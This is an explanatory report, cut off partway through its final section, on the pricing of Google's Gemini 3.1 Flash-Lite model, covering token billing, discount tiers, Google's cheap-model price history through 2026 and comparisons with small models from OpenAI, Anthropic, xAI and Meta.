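# Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's price and Google's position among low-cost AI models

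## What Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is and how its use is billed

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a large language model that Google offers to software developers. It is the cheapest general-purpose model in Google's Gemini 3 series and was released in preview on 3 March 2026. The launch post, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), lists a price of $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. A token is the unit of text, image, audio or video data that a model reads or writes, and providers bill by the token. In English prose, a token is a little shorter than a word. Developers usually write the posted price, which is the public rate before any discount, as $0.25/$1.50, with the input price first.

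Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate in the Gemini 3 series, but it cost more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was priced at $0.10/$0.40. A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and a few settings and discounts can halve the bill or more than double it.

The model accepts text, images, audio and video but returns only text. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, Google Cloud's specification for business customers, lists a context window (the most the model can take in at once) of 1,048,576 tokens and a maximum answer of 65,536 tokens. Customers can send requests from their own programs through the Gemini API, or use Google's cloud platform for businesses, which was called Vertex AI at the launch and is now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google vice president Gerstenhaber (2026) announced on 7 May, in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is now generally available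 on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, that the model had moved from preview to general availability, the stage at which a provider supports a model for production use. Google Cloud has committed not to retire it from its platform before 7 May 2027.

Google pitched Flash-Lite for simple, high-volume work. The launch post lists translation and content moderation. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, the reference page for developers, adds transcription, classifying text and extracting data from it, summarizing documents, and routing. In routing, a cheap model classifies each request by difficulty and passes it to a more expensive model only when necessary. Google's command-line coding tool, Gemini CLI, uses Flash-Lite this way to choose between the larger Flash and Pro models. According to Gerstenhaber, the game-making site Astrocade runs a Flash-Lite safety check on every request for a new game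 and also uses the model to translate players' comments.

### Tokens, thinking and the bill

Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. Audio converts to 32 tokens per second, so an hour of speech is about 115,000 tokens and costs just under six cents as input to Flash-Lite. Audio input costs twice as much per token as text. An image counts by default as 1,120 tokens on the business platform, which costs about three hundredths of a cent.

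Providers price input and output separately because the two put different loads on their hardware. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it produces its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each. For Flash-Lite, Google charges six times as much for an output token as for a text input token.

Before answering, a Gemini 3 model can write out intermediate reasoning. Google bills these thinking tokens at the output rate because the model generates them in the same way as the tokens of its answer. Google's guide to thinking explains that the API returns at most a summary of this reasoning, but Google charges the customer for the full version.

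For a plain text request, then, the bill is:

> cost = input tokens × input price + (answer tokens + thinking tokens) × output price

A 2,000-token input, such as a long email thread with some instructions, costs 2,000 × $0.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0005. A 300-token answer, or roughly 200 words, costs 300 × $1.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00045, which brings the total to $0.00095, just under a tenth of a cent. If the model first writes 1,000 thinking tokens, these add $0.0015 and raise the total to $0.00245, or 2.6 times the cost for an answer of the same length. A million such requests would cost $2,450 with thinking and $950 without it.

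The ratio of input to output tokens matters nearly as much. A classifier that reads 2,000 tokens and returns a ten-token label costs $0.000515 per request, 97% of it for input. Translating 1,000 tokens into a similar number in another language costs $0.00175, 86% of it for output. Google named both jobs as typical work for Flash-Lite, but a change in the output price would affect the cost of translation far more than the cost of classification.

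Developers can limit how much Flash-Lite reasons by choosing one of four thinking levels (minimal, low, medium and high). The default is minimal, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro default to high. Google warns that Flash-Lite may still reason a little on complex tasks at the minimal level, and no setting turns thinking off completely. The older 2.5 Flash-Lite did not think unless a developer turned thinking on.

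The levels also don't set an exact number of thinking tokens; Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes them as relative allowances, without strict guarantees. A developer can count a request's input tokens before sending it, but learns the number of thinking tokens only from the usage figures returned with the answer. The 1,000 thinking tokens in the example above are therefore an assumption, and a real request could use far fewer or far more.

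### The price list and what each discount costs the customer

Google's March price list offered two ways to buy the model, Standard and Batch. On 2 April, *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) introduced two more, Flex and Priority. By May Google had posted rates for all four, and the March rates did not change when the model left preview. The table gives the rates in dollars per million tokens, except for the last row, which is in dollars per million tokens per hour.

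| | Standard | Batch | Flex | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image or video input | $0.25 | $0.125 | $0.125 | $0.45 |
| Audio input | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.90 |
| Output, including thinking tokens | $1.50 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $2.70 |
| Cached text, image or video input | $0.025 | $0.0125 | $0.0125 | $0.045 |
| Cached audio input | $0.05 | $0.025 | $0.025 | $0.09 |
| Cache storage, per hour | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.80 |

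Batch requests are half the price but take longer. A developer submits a large set of requests together, and Google processes them in the background, aiming to finish within 24 hours and retrying any that fail. The request in the example then costs $0.000475 instead of $0.00095. Batch suits a company labeling an archive of old support tickets, but not a chatbot, which has to reply right away.

Flex costs the same as Batch, but a request is not certain to be completed. Google's *Gemini API optimization and inference* sets a target of one to 15 minutes per request, using spare off-peak capacity. It calls Flex traffic "sheddable", meaning that Google may drop requests when ordinary demand rises. Unlike with Batch, developers can send requests one at a time in the ordinary way. This suits agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps), because each step needs the result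 of the one before, and waiting up to a day for Batch to return each result would be impractical.

Priority adds 80% to Flash-Lite's Standard rate, bringing the example to $0.00171, and Google promises not to push these requests aside for other traffic. Only customers in the two upper bands of paid use can use it. Loher and Harrirou explain that if a customer exceeds the Priority limit, Google serves the excess requests at the Standard tier so that they don't fail, and that each response shows which tier served it. Priority's existence suggests that Standard service can get slow or unreliable at busy times, and Google's own comparison rates Standard reliability only "High / Medium-high".

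Google charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, which are tokens it has kept from an earlier request. This reduces the bill for the many applications that send the same long block of text with every request, such as a set of instructions or a manual. Google's *Context caching* describes two forms. Implicit caching is automatic and can give the customer the lower rate when a new prompt begins like a recent one, but the discount is not guaranteed. With explicit caching, the developer chooses the text to store and is guaranteed the lower rate, but also pays for storage. Storage costs $1.00 per million tokens per hour and each reuse saves $0.225 per million, so an hour-long cache recovers its storage cost only from the fifth reuse onward.

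Short prompts may not qualify for implicit caching. The minimum was 1,024 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash, and Google later listed 4,096 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and its successors. The caching discount combines with the other discounts, and cached text in a Batch job costs $0.0125 per million tokens, a twentieth of the headline input price. Caching doesn't lower the price of output. If 1,800 of the 2,000 input tokens in the example come from an implicit cache, the bill falls from $0.00095 to $0.000545, and the 300-token answer accounts for more than four fifths of the new total. The lowest posted rate for paid output is $0.75 per million tokens.

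Web search can easily cost more than all of this. If a developer lets Flash-Lite use Google Search, the first 5,000 prompts a month are free, an allowance shared by all Gemini 3 models. After that, Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches, or 1.4 cents each. One search costs almost 15 times as much as the whole example request, and one request can trigger several searches. Google Maps lookups carry the same charge after their own 5,000 free prompts.

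Google also offers a free tier, with no charge for input, output or thinking tokens. This tier has tighter request limits and excludes caching and search. Google uses content from free users to improve its products, which it does not do with paying customers' content. For a business that handles its own customers' messages, this is probably reason enough to pay. Enterprise customers can get volume discounts, at rates Google does not publish. The heaviest users, for whom Flash-Lite is meant, may therefore pay less than any figure in the table.

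In October 2026, Google still charged $0.25/$1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It had changed its description of the model from "our most cost-efficient" to "a cost-efficient model", and it also offered the newer, more expensive Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite

Google sold its main models in three tiers up through the Gemini 3 series. Pro is the most capable and expensive, and Google recommends it for complex tasks that need broad knowledge and advanced reasoning. Flash is the middle tier, and Flash-Lite is the lowest. When Flash-Lite came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2/$12 and Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.50/$3, so Flash-Lite was half the price of Flash and an eighth of the price of Pro.

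The claim that Flash-Lite costs one eighth as much as Pro appears in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, a short note the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published on the day of the launch. Coverage often attributes the figure to Google, but Google promised only "a fraction of the cost of larger models" in its launch post. The figure is correct for both input and output on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. For longer prompts, Pro's price rises to $4 for input and $18 for output while Flash-Lite's stays the same, so Flash-Lite costs one sixteenth as much for input and one twelfth as much for output.

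Flash-Lite's price per token is one-eighth of Pro's, but the two models may use different numbers of tokens for the same request. Pro's thinking level is high by default, and its thinking can't be turned off. If Pro used 1,000 thinking tokens on the example request and Flash-Lite used none at its minimal setting, Pro would cost $0.0196 and Flash-Lite $0.00095, making Pro about 20 times as expensive. If Flash-Lite needed many more thinking tokens than Pro to reach the same answer, Pro would cost well under eight times as much. Posted prices don't show which case is closer for a given job, so independent testers measure cost per task, the total cost of completing a piece of work with a model.

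Google's launch scores put Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite above the larger, older Gemini 2.5 Flash on most tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), the model card, reports a score of 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 82.8% for 2.5 Flash and 66.7% for 2.5 Flash-Lite. The new model scored lower than 2.5 Flash on a factuality suite (40.6% to 50.4%) and on retrieving details from a million-token prompt (12.3% to 21.0%). Google also advertised output 45% faster than that of 2.5 Flash, which overstates the improvement somewhat because 2.5 Flash-Lite was already just as fast, at 366 tokens per second to the new model's 363.

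Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) states that the tests used high thinking unless otherwise indicated, but the model's default thinking level is minimal. A developer who wants the performance in Google's table has to raise that level and pay $1.50 per million thinking tokens.

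## Google's posted prices for Flash and Flash-Lite, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, Google has posted a higher price for each new model in its cheapest Gemini line, which began with 1.5 Flash-8B and continued with four Flash-Lite models. Across the five models, the input price rose about eightfold and the output price about 17-fold. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite brought the largest single increase, in March 2026, but prices rose both before and after it. The models also improved, so these are not successive prices for the same product.

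### The prices in order

The table gives Google's Standard prices in dollars per million tokens of text. The last column shows what a million copies of the earlier example request would cost, each with 2,000 input tokens, 300 output tokens and no thinking. It assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, although actual counts differ between models.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | A million example requests |
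|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 Flash | $0.075 | $0.30 | $240 |
| 2024 | 1.5 Flash-8B | about $0.037 | $0.15 | about $120 |
| February 2025 | 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | $320 |
| February 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | $0.075 | $0.30 | $240 |
| June 2025 (repriced) | 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1,350 |
| July 2025 | 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $0.40 | $320 |
| December 2025 | 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $1,900 |
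| March 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $950 |
| May 2026 | 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 | $5,700 |
| July 2026 | 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $7.50 | $5,250 |
| July 2026 | 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1,350 |
| August 2026 | 3.7 Flash | $0.75, then $1.50 | $3.75, then $7.50 | $2,625, then $5,250 |
| September 2026 | 3.8 Flash | $0.75, then $1.50 | $3.75, then $7.50 | $2,625, then $5,250 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $5,250 |

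Most of these figures come from a price list that Google posted in mid-August 2026. That list goes back only to the 2.0 models, so the two rows for 2024 come from other companies' records. Price Per Token's tracker, *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)*, lists 1.5 Flash at $0.075 for input and $0.30 for output, and Flash-8B at about half that. *Introduction to Google Gemini*, a guide from the software consultancy MetaCTO, lists 1.5 Flash at $0.075 to $0.15 for input and $0.30 to $0.60 for output, because Google charged more for long prompts. Later Flash and Flash-Lite models have one text price for prompts of any length.

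Google has published two different prices for 2.0 Flash. The Gemini API price list has it at $0.10/$0.40, but in late August Google Cloud listed it for business customers at $0.15/$0.60, which is 50% more. Every later model in the table that appears on both lists has the same text prices on each.

In the output column, the figures for the 2.0 models are what Google's list calls simply the "output price", while those from 2.5 onward also cover thinking tokens. Up to 2.0, an output token cost four times as much as an input token. The ratio was more than eight for 2.5 Flash, six for 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, and five for the models from 3.6 Flash to Hydrogen. Output-heavy jobs have therefore risen in price faster than input-heavy ones, even without counting thinking tokens.

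Google has raised prices mostly by releasing new models and seldom by changing the price of an existing one. It repriced 2.5 Flash in June 2025, but then kept it at $0.30/$2.50. VePrompts' price-tracking page, *Google*, dates 2.5 Flash-Lite to 22 July 2025 and shows no price change since. Google's price lists from May and August 2026 show the same text prices for 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Developers who stayed on an old model kept the old price as long as Google served that model.

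The one exception is that on 1 July 2026 Google Cloud began charging 10% more for the generally available Gemini 3 models when a customer uses a non-global endpoint, an address that handles requests in a chosen region instead of wherever Google has capacity. Companies with rules about where their data may go tend to need these endpoints, through which 3.1 Flash-Lite now costs $0.275/$1.65. Google Cloud lists no regional surcharge for 2.5 Flash-Lite.

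### The March change against three older prices

In March 2026 a developer could compare 3.1 Flash-Lite's prices with those of the previous Flash-Lite, the larger 2.5 Flash, or 3 Flash from the same series, with very different results. This table shows the change in each price and in the bill for three jobs: labeling (2,000 tokens in, 10 out), the example request (2,000 in, 300 out) and translation (1,000 in, 1,000 out).

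| 3.1 Flash-Lite compared with | Input price | Output price | Labeling | Example request | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash-Lite | +150% | +275% | +152% | +197% | +250% |
| 2.5 Flash | −17% | −40% | −18% | −30% | −38% |
| 3 Flash | −50% | −50% | −50% | −50% | −50% |

Against 2.5 Flash-Lite, the size of the increase depends on the mix of input and output. For a job with *i* input tokens and *o* output tokens, the new bill divided by the old one is

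> (0.25*i* + 1.50*o*) ÷ (0.10*i* + 0.40*o*)

The new cost is 2.5 times the old for a job with almost no output and 3.75 times for one with almost no input. It is exactly three times the old cost when there are six input tokens for every output token, which is close to the ratio in the example request. "Tripled" is a fair summary for a lot of ordinary work, but it understates the increase for translation.

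That was the word in the headline of The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*, which compared the new prices with those of 2.5 Flash-Lite. VentureBeat made the opposite claim in a heading, calling the model "cheaper than its predecessor, Flash-Lite 2.5". This is wrong, as 2.5 Flash-Lite cost less than half as much for input and just over a quarter as much for output.

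The text below VentureBeat's heading never gives a price for 2.5 Flash-Lite. It compares the new model with 2.5 Flash, at $0.30 for input, and calls 2.5 Flash the predecessor. The heading probably applies this correct comparison to 2.5 Flash-Lite by mistake. VentureBeat also told developers that moving to the new Gemini models meant better performance "at the same or lower price points". That was true for developers moving from 2.5 Flash to the new Flash-Lite, but those who had chosen Google's cheapest model would pay more.

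In its launch post, Google called 3.1 Flash-Lite its "most cost-efficient Gemini 3 series model". This was accurate but selective, because it compared the model only with others in the series, which all cost at least twice as much. But Google also included the prices of the older 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash in its launch table, which The Decoder reprinted.

The right comparison for each developer is with the model they would otherwise use. Someone running 2.5 Flash could move down a tier to 3.1 Flash-Lite, pay 17% to 40% less per token and, on Google's launch scores, get better results on most tests. Someone already getting good enough results from 2.5 Flash-Lite on simple labeling would pay two and a half times as much for an improvement that might not change the labels. The Decoder reports that 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 12 points above 2.5 Flash-Lite.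 That is a large improvement, but it justifies the higher price only for work that the older model did badly.

Google's discounts did not offset the price increase either. Even at the Batch rate, which comes with slower service, 3.1 Flash-Lite costs 25% more for input and 88% more for output than 2.5 Flash-Lite did at the full Standard rate. For a company that needs a regional endpoint, the increase over 2.5 Flash-Lite has been 175% for input and about 313% for output since July.

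The headlines also left out the price of web search, which changed between the 2.5 and 3 series. With the 2.5 Flash models, the first 1,500 prompts a day that use Google Search are free, and Google then charges $35 per 1,000 prompts, however many searches each one triggers. With the Gemini 3 models, only 5,000 prompts a month are free, and Google then charges $14 per 1,000 searches. An application that sends 1,000 such prompts a day, each needing one search, would pay nothing for search on 2.5 Flash-Lite. On 3.1 Flash-Lite, about 25,000 of its 30,000 monthly searches would exceed the free allowance and cost $350, while the tokens for 30,000 example requests cost $28.50. Past the free allowances, the newer terms are cheaper if a prompt triggers no more than two searches.

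### New Flash-Lite models at old Flash prices

On the Gemini API price list, three of the four Flash-Lite models have exactly the price of an earlier Flash model:

- 2.0 Flash-Lite costs $0.075/$0.30, the same as 1.5 Flash.
- 2.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.10/$0.40, the same as 2.0 Flash.
- 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30/$2.50, the same as 2.5 Flash.

Google did not follow the same practice with 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026. If it had, the model would have cost $0.30/$2.50, and the million example requests would have come to $1,350 instead of $950. The March price was still a steep increase over 2.5 Flash-Lite. Four and a half months later, Google launched 3.5 Flash-Lite at the 2.5 Flash price, which was 20% higher than 3.1 Flash-Lite's for input and 67% higher for output.

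Three exact matches are unlikely to be an accident. They let customers move from last year's Flash to this year's Flash-Lite and get a newer model at the same rates, and Google's migration advice fits that purpose. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* recommends 3.5 Flash-Lite to developers using 2.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite, and calls it a "strong migration path" from 2.5 Flash. It reports that 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 18.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, against 11.0% for 2.5 Flash, and 74.5% against 63.7% on a test of reading scientific charts. The recommendation doesn't mention 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose users would pay three times as much for input and more than six times as much for output if they switched.

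Google now makes the same substitution automatically. According to TrustList's *Gemini API reroutes 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash calls from 1 December*, Google answers requests for 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash-Lite and bills them at the newer model's rates. The two models' rates for text are the same.

Audio is also cheaper with 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google charges $0.30 per million audio tokens, the same as for text, compared with $0.50 for 3.1 Flash-Lite and $1.00 for 2.5 Flash. If the transcript of an hour of speech runs to 12,000 tokens, producing it costs about 6.5 cents with 3.5 Flash-Lite and 7.6 cents with 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the newer model is cheaper for transcription despite its higher output price. The same job costs just under four cents with 2.5 Flash-Lite.

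Middle-tier prices rose further. In December 2025, Google released 3 Flash, which cost 67% more than 2.5 Flash for input and 20% more for output. In May 2026, it tripled both prices with 3.5 Flash. On the day of that release, Willison called the increase "a notable price bump" and calculated that 3.5 Flash cost six times as much as 3.1 Flash-Lite. At $1.50/$9, it cost three quarters as much as 3.1 Pro, then Google's most expensive tier. Google made its first cut in July, lowering the output price by a sixth to $7.50 for 3.6 Flash and keeping the input price at $1.50.

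By then Flash cost about what Pro had cost in 2025. Google's August list still had 2.5 Pro at $1.25/$10 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. At these prices, a million example requests cost $5,500 with 2.5 Pro, $5,700 with 3.5 Flash and $5,250 with 3.6 Flash. The match is less exact than for Flash-Lite, but TrustList reports that Google likewise now reroutes requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash.

Comparisons by tier name therefore mislead over any period longer than a few months. In December 2026, "Flash-Lite" means a model that has the same price as 2025's Flash, $0.30/$2.50, and scores better on the tests Google chose to report. Within a year, the rates for the newest Flash-Lite model rose threefold for input and more than sixfold for output. Google has released no new Flash-Lite model at the earlier price of $0.10/$0.40 since July 2025.

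Google's labels are also confusing. The August list describes 3.5 Flash-Lite as "our most cost-efficient GA model" (GA stands for general availability), 3.1 Flash-Lite as "our most cost-efficient model" and 2.5 Flash-Lite as "our smallest and most cost effective model". Their prices for the example workload were $1,350, $950 and $320, respectively.

### Introductory prices and the position in December 2026

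Google released four Flash and Flash-Lite models in just over six weeks in the summer of 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Doshi, 2026) announced the first two on 21 July. *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) described the third on 13 August as Google's "most intelligent workhorse model yet for coding and agents". *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) announced the fourth, 3.8 Flash, on 2 September, also for use in agents.

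Google launched 3.7 Flash at an introductory price. Its August list prices the model at $0.75/$3.75 through 31 December 2026 and $1.50/$7.50 from 1 January 2027. Google gave 3.6 Flash, then a few weeks old, the same temporary reduction. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026) reported that 3.8 Flash started at the same rates. The discount also covers Batch, Flex, Priority and cached tokens. According to a note on Google Cloud's August list, business customers receive it as credits worth 50% of net spending.

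By December the offer had changed slightly. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* now mentions only 3.8 and 3.7 Flash in its notice about introductory rates, and Google's guide to the July models lists 3.6 Flash at $1.50/$7.50. The guide may just be quoting the undiscounted rate, but if 3.6 Flash has lost its discount, it now costs twice as much as either of its successors.

The discount temporarily narrows the price gap between tiers. At $0.75/$3.75, 3.8 Flash costs two and a half times as much as 3.5 Flash-Lite for input but only one and a half times as much for output. The million example requests cost $2,625 with Flash and $1,350 with Flash-Lite, less than double. From 1 January the same requests will cost $5,250 with Flash, twice the discounted price and almost four times the Flash-Lite figure. Google announced the increase in advance, but some developers who chose Flash in the autumn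 because it was only a little more expensive may wish in January that they had chosen differently.

The Gemini 4 series has not brought a new low price. Its cheapest model is Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at $1.50/$7.50. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* dates the release to 12 November and calls the model the successor to the Flash line. The other general models on Google Cloud's December list are Neon, at $3/$15, and Carbon and Argon, which both rose to $4/$20 on 1 December when another temporary half-price offer ended. The list has no Gemini 4 counterpart to Flash-Lite. Hydrogen costs six times as much as 3.1 Flash-Lite for input and five times as much for output, and even its Batch rate of $0.75/$3.75 is well above 3.1 Flash-Lite's standard rate.

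From January, Hydrogen and 3.8 Flash will have the same posted price but different charges for repeated text. Cached input costs a twentieth of the normal rate with Hydrogen, or $0.075 per million tokens, and a tenth with 3.8 Flash, which will come to $0.15. But Google plans to charge $1.875 per million tokens for writing text into Hydrogen's cache, starting on 12 January 2027. Hydrogen will be cheaper when a stored prompt is read many times, but may not be when it is read only once or twice.

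Google's low-cost range at the end of 2026 consists of models from earlier series. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was still at its launch price in October. Google still listed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10/$0.40 in late August. Among Gemini text models, only 2.0 Flash-Lite was cheaper, though 2.0 Flash had the same price on the Gemini API. The newest model in the tier, 3.5 Flash-Lite, costs $0.30/$2.50, and Google offers no recent model at the 2025 price.

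### Tokens, private discounts and margins

Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are the clearest case of models with the same posted prices costing different amounts to run. Their prices have been identical since 3.8 Flash came out, but Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Flash Costs 57% More to Run Than 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis paid 57% more to run the same benchmark on the newer model. The price table doesn't show this increase, which is larger than the listed 20% rise in the input price from 3.1 to 3.5 Flash-Lite.

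Comparing per-token prices can also make a newer model look more expensive than it is to use. According to Google's guide, 3.6 Flash finishes multi-step work with fewer reasoning steps, turns and calls to outside tools than 3.5 Flash. If that holds for a customer's workload, the saving is greater than the one-sixth cut in the output price. Default settings also affect the bill, since 3.5 and 3.6 Flash start at medium thinking and 3 Flash at high. A developer who switched from 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash without changing the settings paid three times as much per token, but not necessarily per request.

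Large customers also don't always pay the posted rate. Besides volume discounts, Google Cloud sells Flexible Savings Plans, which lower the price for customers who commit to a level of spending. TrustList also describes an invitation-only tier for Hydrogen, called Contributor, which costs half the Standard rate and lets Google use the customer's requests to improve its products. Flash-Lite is meant for companies that process billions of tokens a day, and those companies are the most likely to have their own terms. If such a company's discount on the new model was smaller than its discount on the old one, its price rose by more than the published increases of 150% and 275% in March.

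Profit is the hardest thing to infer from Google's posted prices. Google charges between $0.75 and $2.70 per million output tokens for 3.1 Flash-Lite, depending on the type of service, and sells 3.8 Flash at half price for four months. These prices show what Google is willing to accept, at least for a while. To tell whether $0.75 covers the cost of producing those tokens, or whether $1.50 leaves a wide margin, a buyer would also need to know about Google's hardware and how fully it is used.

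## Posted prices of small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta

When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026, it cost less than some small models from other large US companies and more than others. By December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each sold a newer small model at $0.10/$0.50 for prompts of ordinary length, less than half what Google charges for 3.1 or 3.5 Flash-Lite. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been raising their small-model prices, but both cut them deeply in the second half of 2026, while Google did not cut the price of Flash-Lite.

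### The rivals in Google's launch table

Google's launch table compared 3.1 Flash-Lite with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The table below adds two OpenAI models that Google left out. The last column again shows the cost of a million requests, each with 2,000 input tokens, 300 output tokens and no thinking.

| Model | In Google's table | Input | Output | A million example requests |
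|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | No | $0.05 | $0.40 | $220 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | No | $0.10 | $0.40 | $320 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Yes | $0.20 | $0.50 | $550 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Yes | $0.25 | $1.50 | $950 |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | $0.25 | $2.00 | $1,100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3,500 |

Flash-Lite cost a quarter as much as Haiku 4.5 for input and 30% as much for output. Its input price was the same as GPT-5 mini's and its output price was 25% lower, so a labeling job cost about the same with either model, while translation cost 22% less with Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite cost 25% more than Grok 4.1 Fast for input and three times as much for output.

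TechRadar's *Google reveals dev-focused Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite* counted six of 11 benchmarks on which the new model beat these rivals. It was also much faster, producing 363 tokens per second against 145 for Grok, 108 for Haiku and 71 for GPT-5 mini, according to Google's table, reprinted by The Decoder. But Grok, at a third of Flash-Lite's output price, scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam (17.6% to 16.0%), a coding test (76.5% to 72.0%) and the factuality suite (42.1% to 40.6%). Google had a good case on speed and a fair one on quality, but Flash-Lite didn't have the lowest price in the table.

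Including OpenAI's nano models, which are smaller than mini, would have made this more obvious. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5 nano at a fifth of 3.1 Flash-Lite's input price and about a quarter of its output price. GPT-4.1 nano costs the same as Google's 2.5 Flash-Lite. Leaving the nano models out is defensible because GPT-5 mini was already roughly level with 3.1 Flash-Lite on Google's tests, and a smaller model would probably have done worse. But a developer who wants Flash-Lite for classification or routing may not need the higher scores and would want to know about a model with a $0.05 input price. VentureBeat's longer price comparison also omits the nano models, and the only OpenAI models it includes are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

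Google changed the models in its comparison when it released 3.5 Flash-Lite in July. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), drops Grok and replaces GPT-5 mini with the newer GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $0.75/$4.50. At $0.30/$2.50, 3.5 Flash-Lite cost less than GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5, but 20% more than GPT-5 mini for input and 25% more for output. Google again omitted the nano size, although GPT-5.4 nano cost $0.20/$1.25, a third less than 3.5 Flash-Lite for input and half as much for output.

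The newer mini, GPT-5.4 mini, was a strong competitor to 3.5 Flash-Lite on quality. It scored higher on command-line coding (59.2% to 54.0%) and on reading scientific charts without tools (80.3% to 74.5%). Flash-Lite scored higher on operating a computer (74.0% to 72.1%) and much higher on retrieving details from long prompts (72.2% to 42.7%).

### How the cheap tiers moved at OpenAI and Anthropic

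This table follows each company's small models from 2024.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | A million example requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $480 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini | $0.40 | $1.60 | $1,280 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 | $0.40 | $320 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | $1,100 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 | $220 |
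| 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $2,850 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $775 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $3,800 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after a cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $760 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $350 |
| 2024 | Claude Haiku 3 | $0.25 | $1.25 | $875 |
| November 2024 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3,500 |
| December 2024 | Claude Haiku 3.5, after a cut | $0.80 | $4.00 | $2,800 |
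| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3,500 |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $350 |

OpenAI's prices for small models mostly rose until the summer of 2026. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 mini, the input price rose fivefold and the output price 7.5-fold. However, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had lower input prices than GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, respectively.

OpenAI then dropped the mini and nano names. Willison (2026) quoted its June announcement of GPT-5.6, which came in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. Luna, the smallest, cost $1/$6. In less than a year, the price of the smallest model in OpenAI's newest series had risen 20-fold for input and 15-fold for output, much more than Google's over the same period. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since Luna may have been closer in size to a mini than to a nano, and developers could still buy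 the older nano models.

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, to $0.20/$1.20, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Google had launched the more expensive 3.5 Flash-Lite nine days earlier. Willison (2026) noted that Luna was now cheaper than 3.1 Flash-Lite and wrote that the cut "completely changes the landscape" for low-priced models.

OpenAI attributed part of the saving to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had rewritten the company's kernels, the code that carries out a model's arithmetic on the chips. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI says this cut serving costs by 20%. That is far less than the 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings, accepted a lower margin, or both.

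On 22 September, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-6 Luna and halved the input price again. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited the price cut to improvements in caching and inference (running a trained model).

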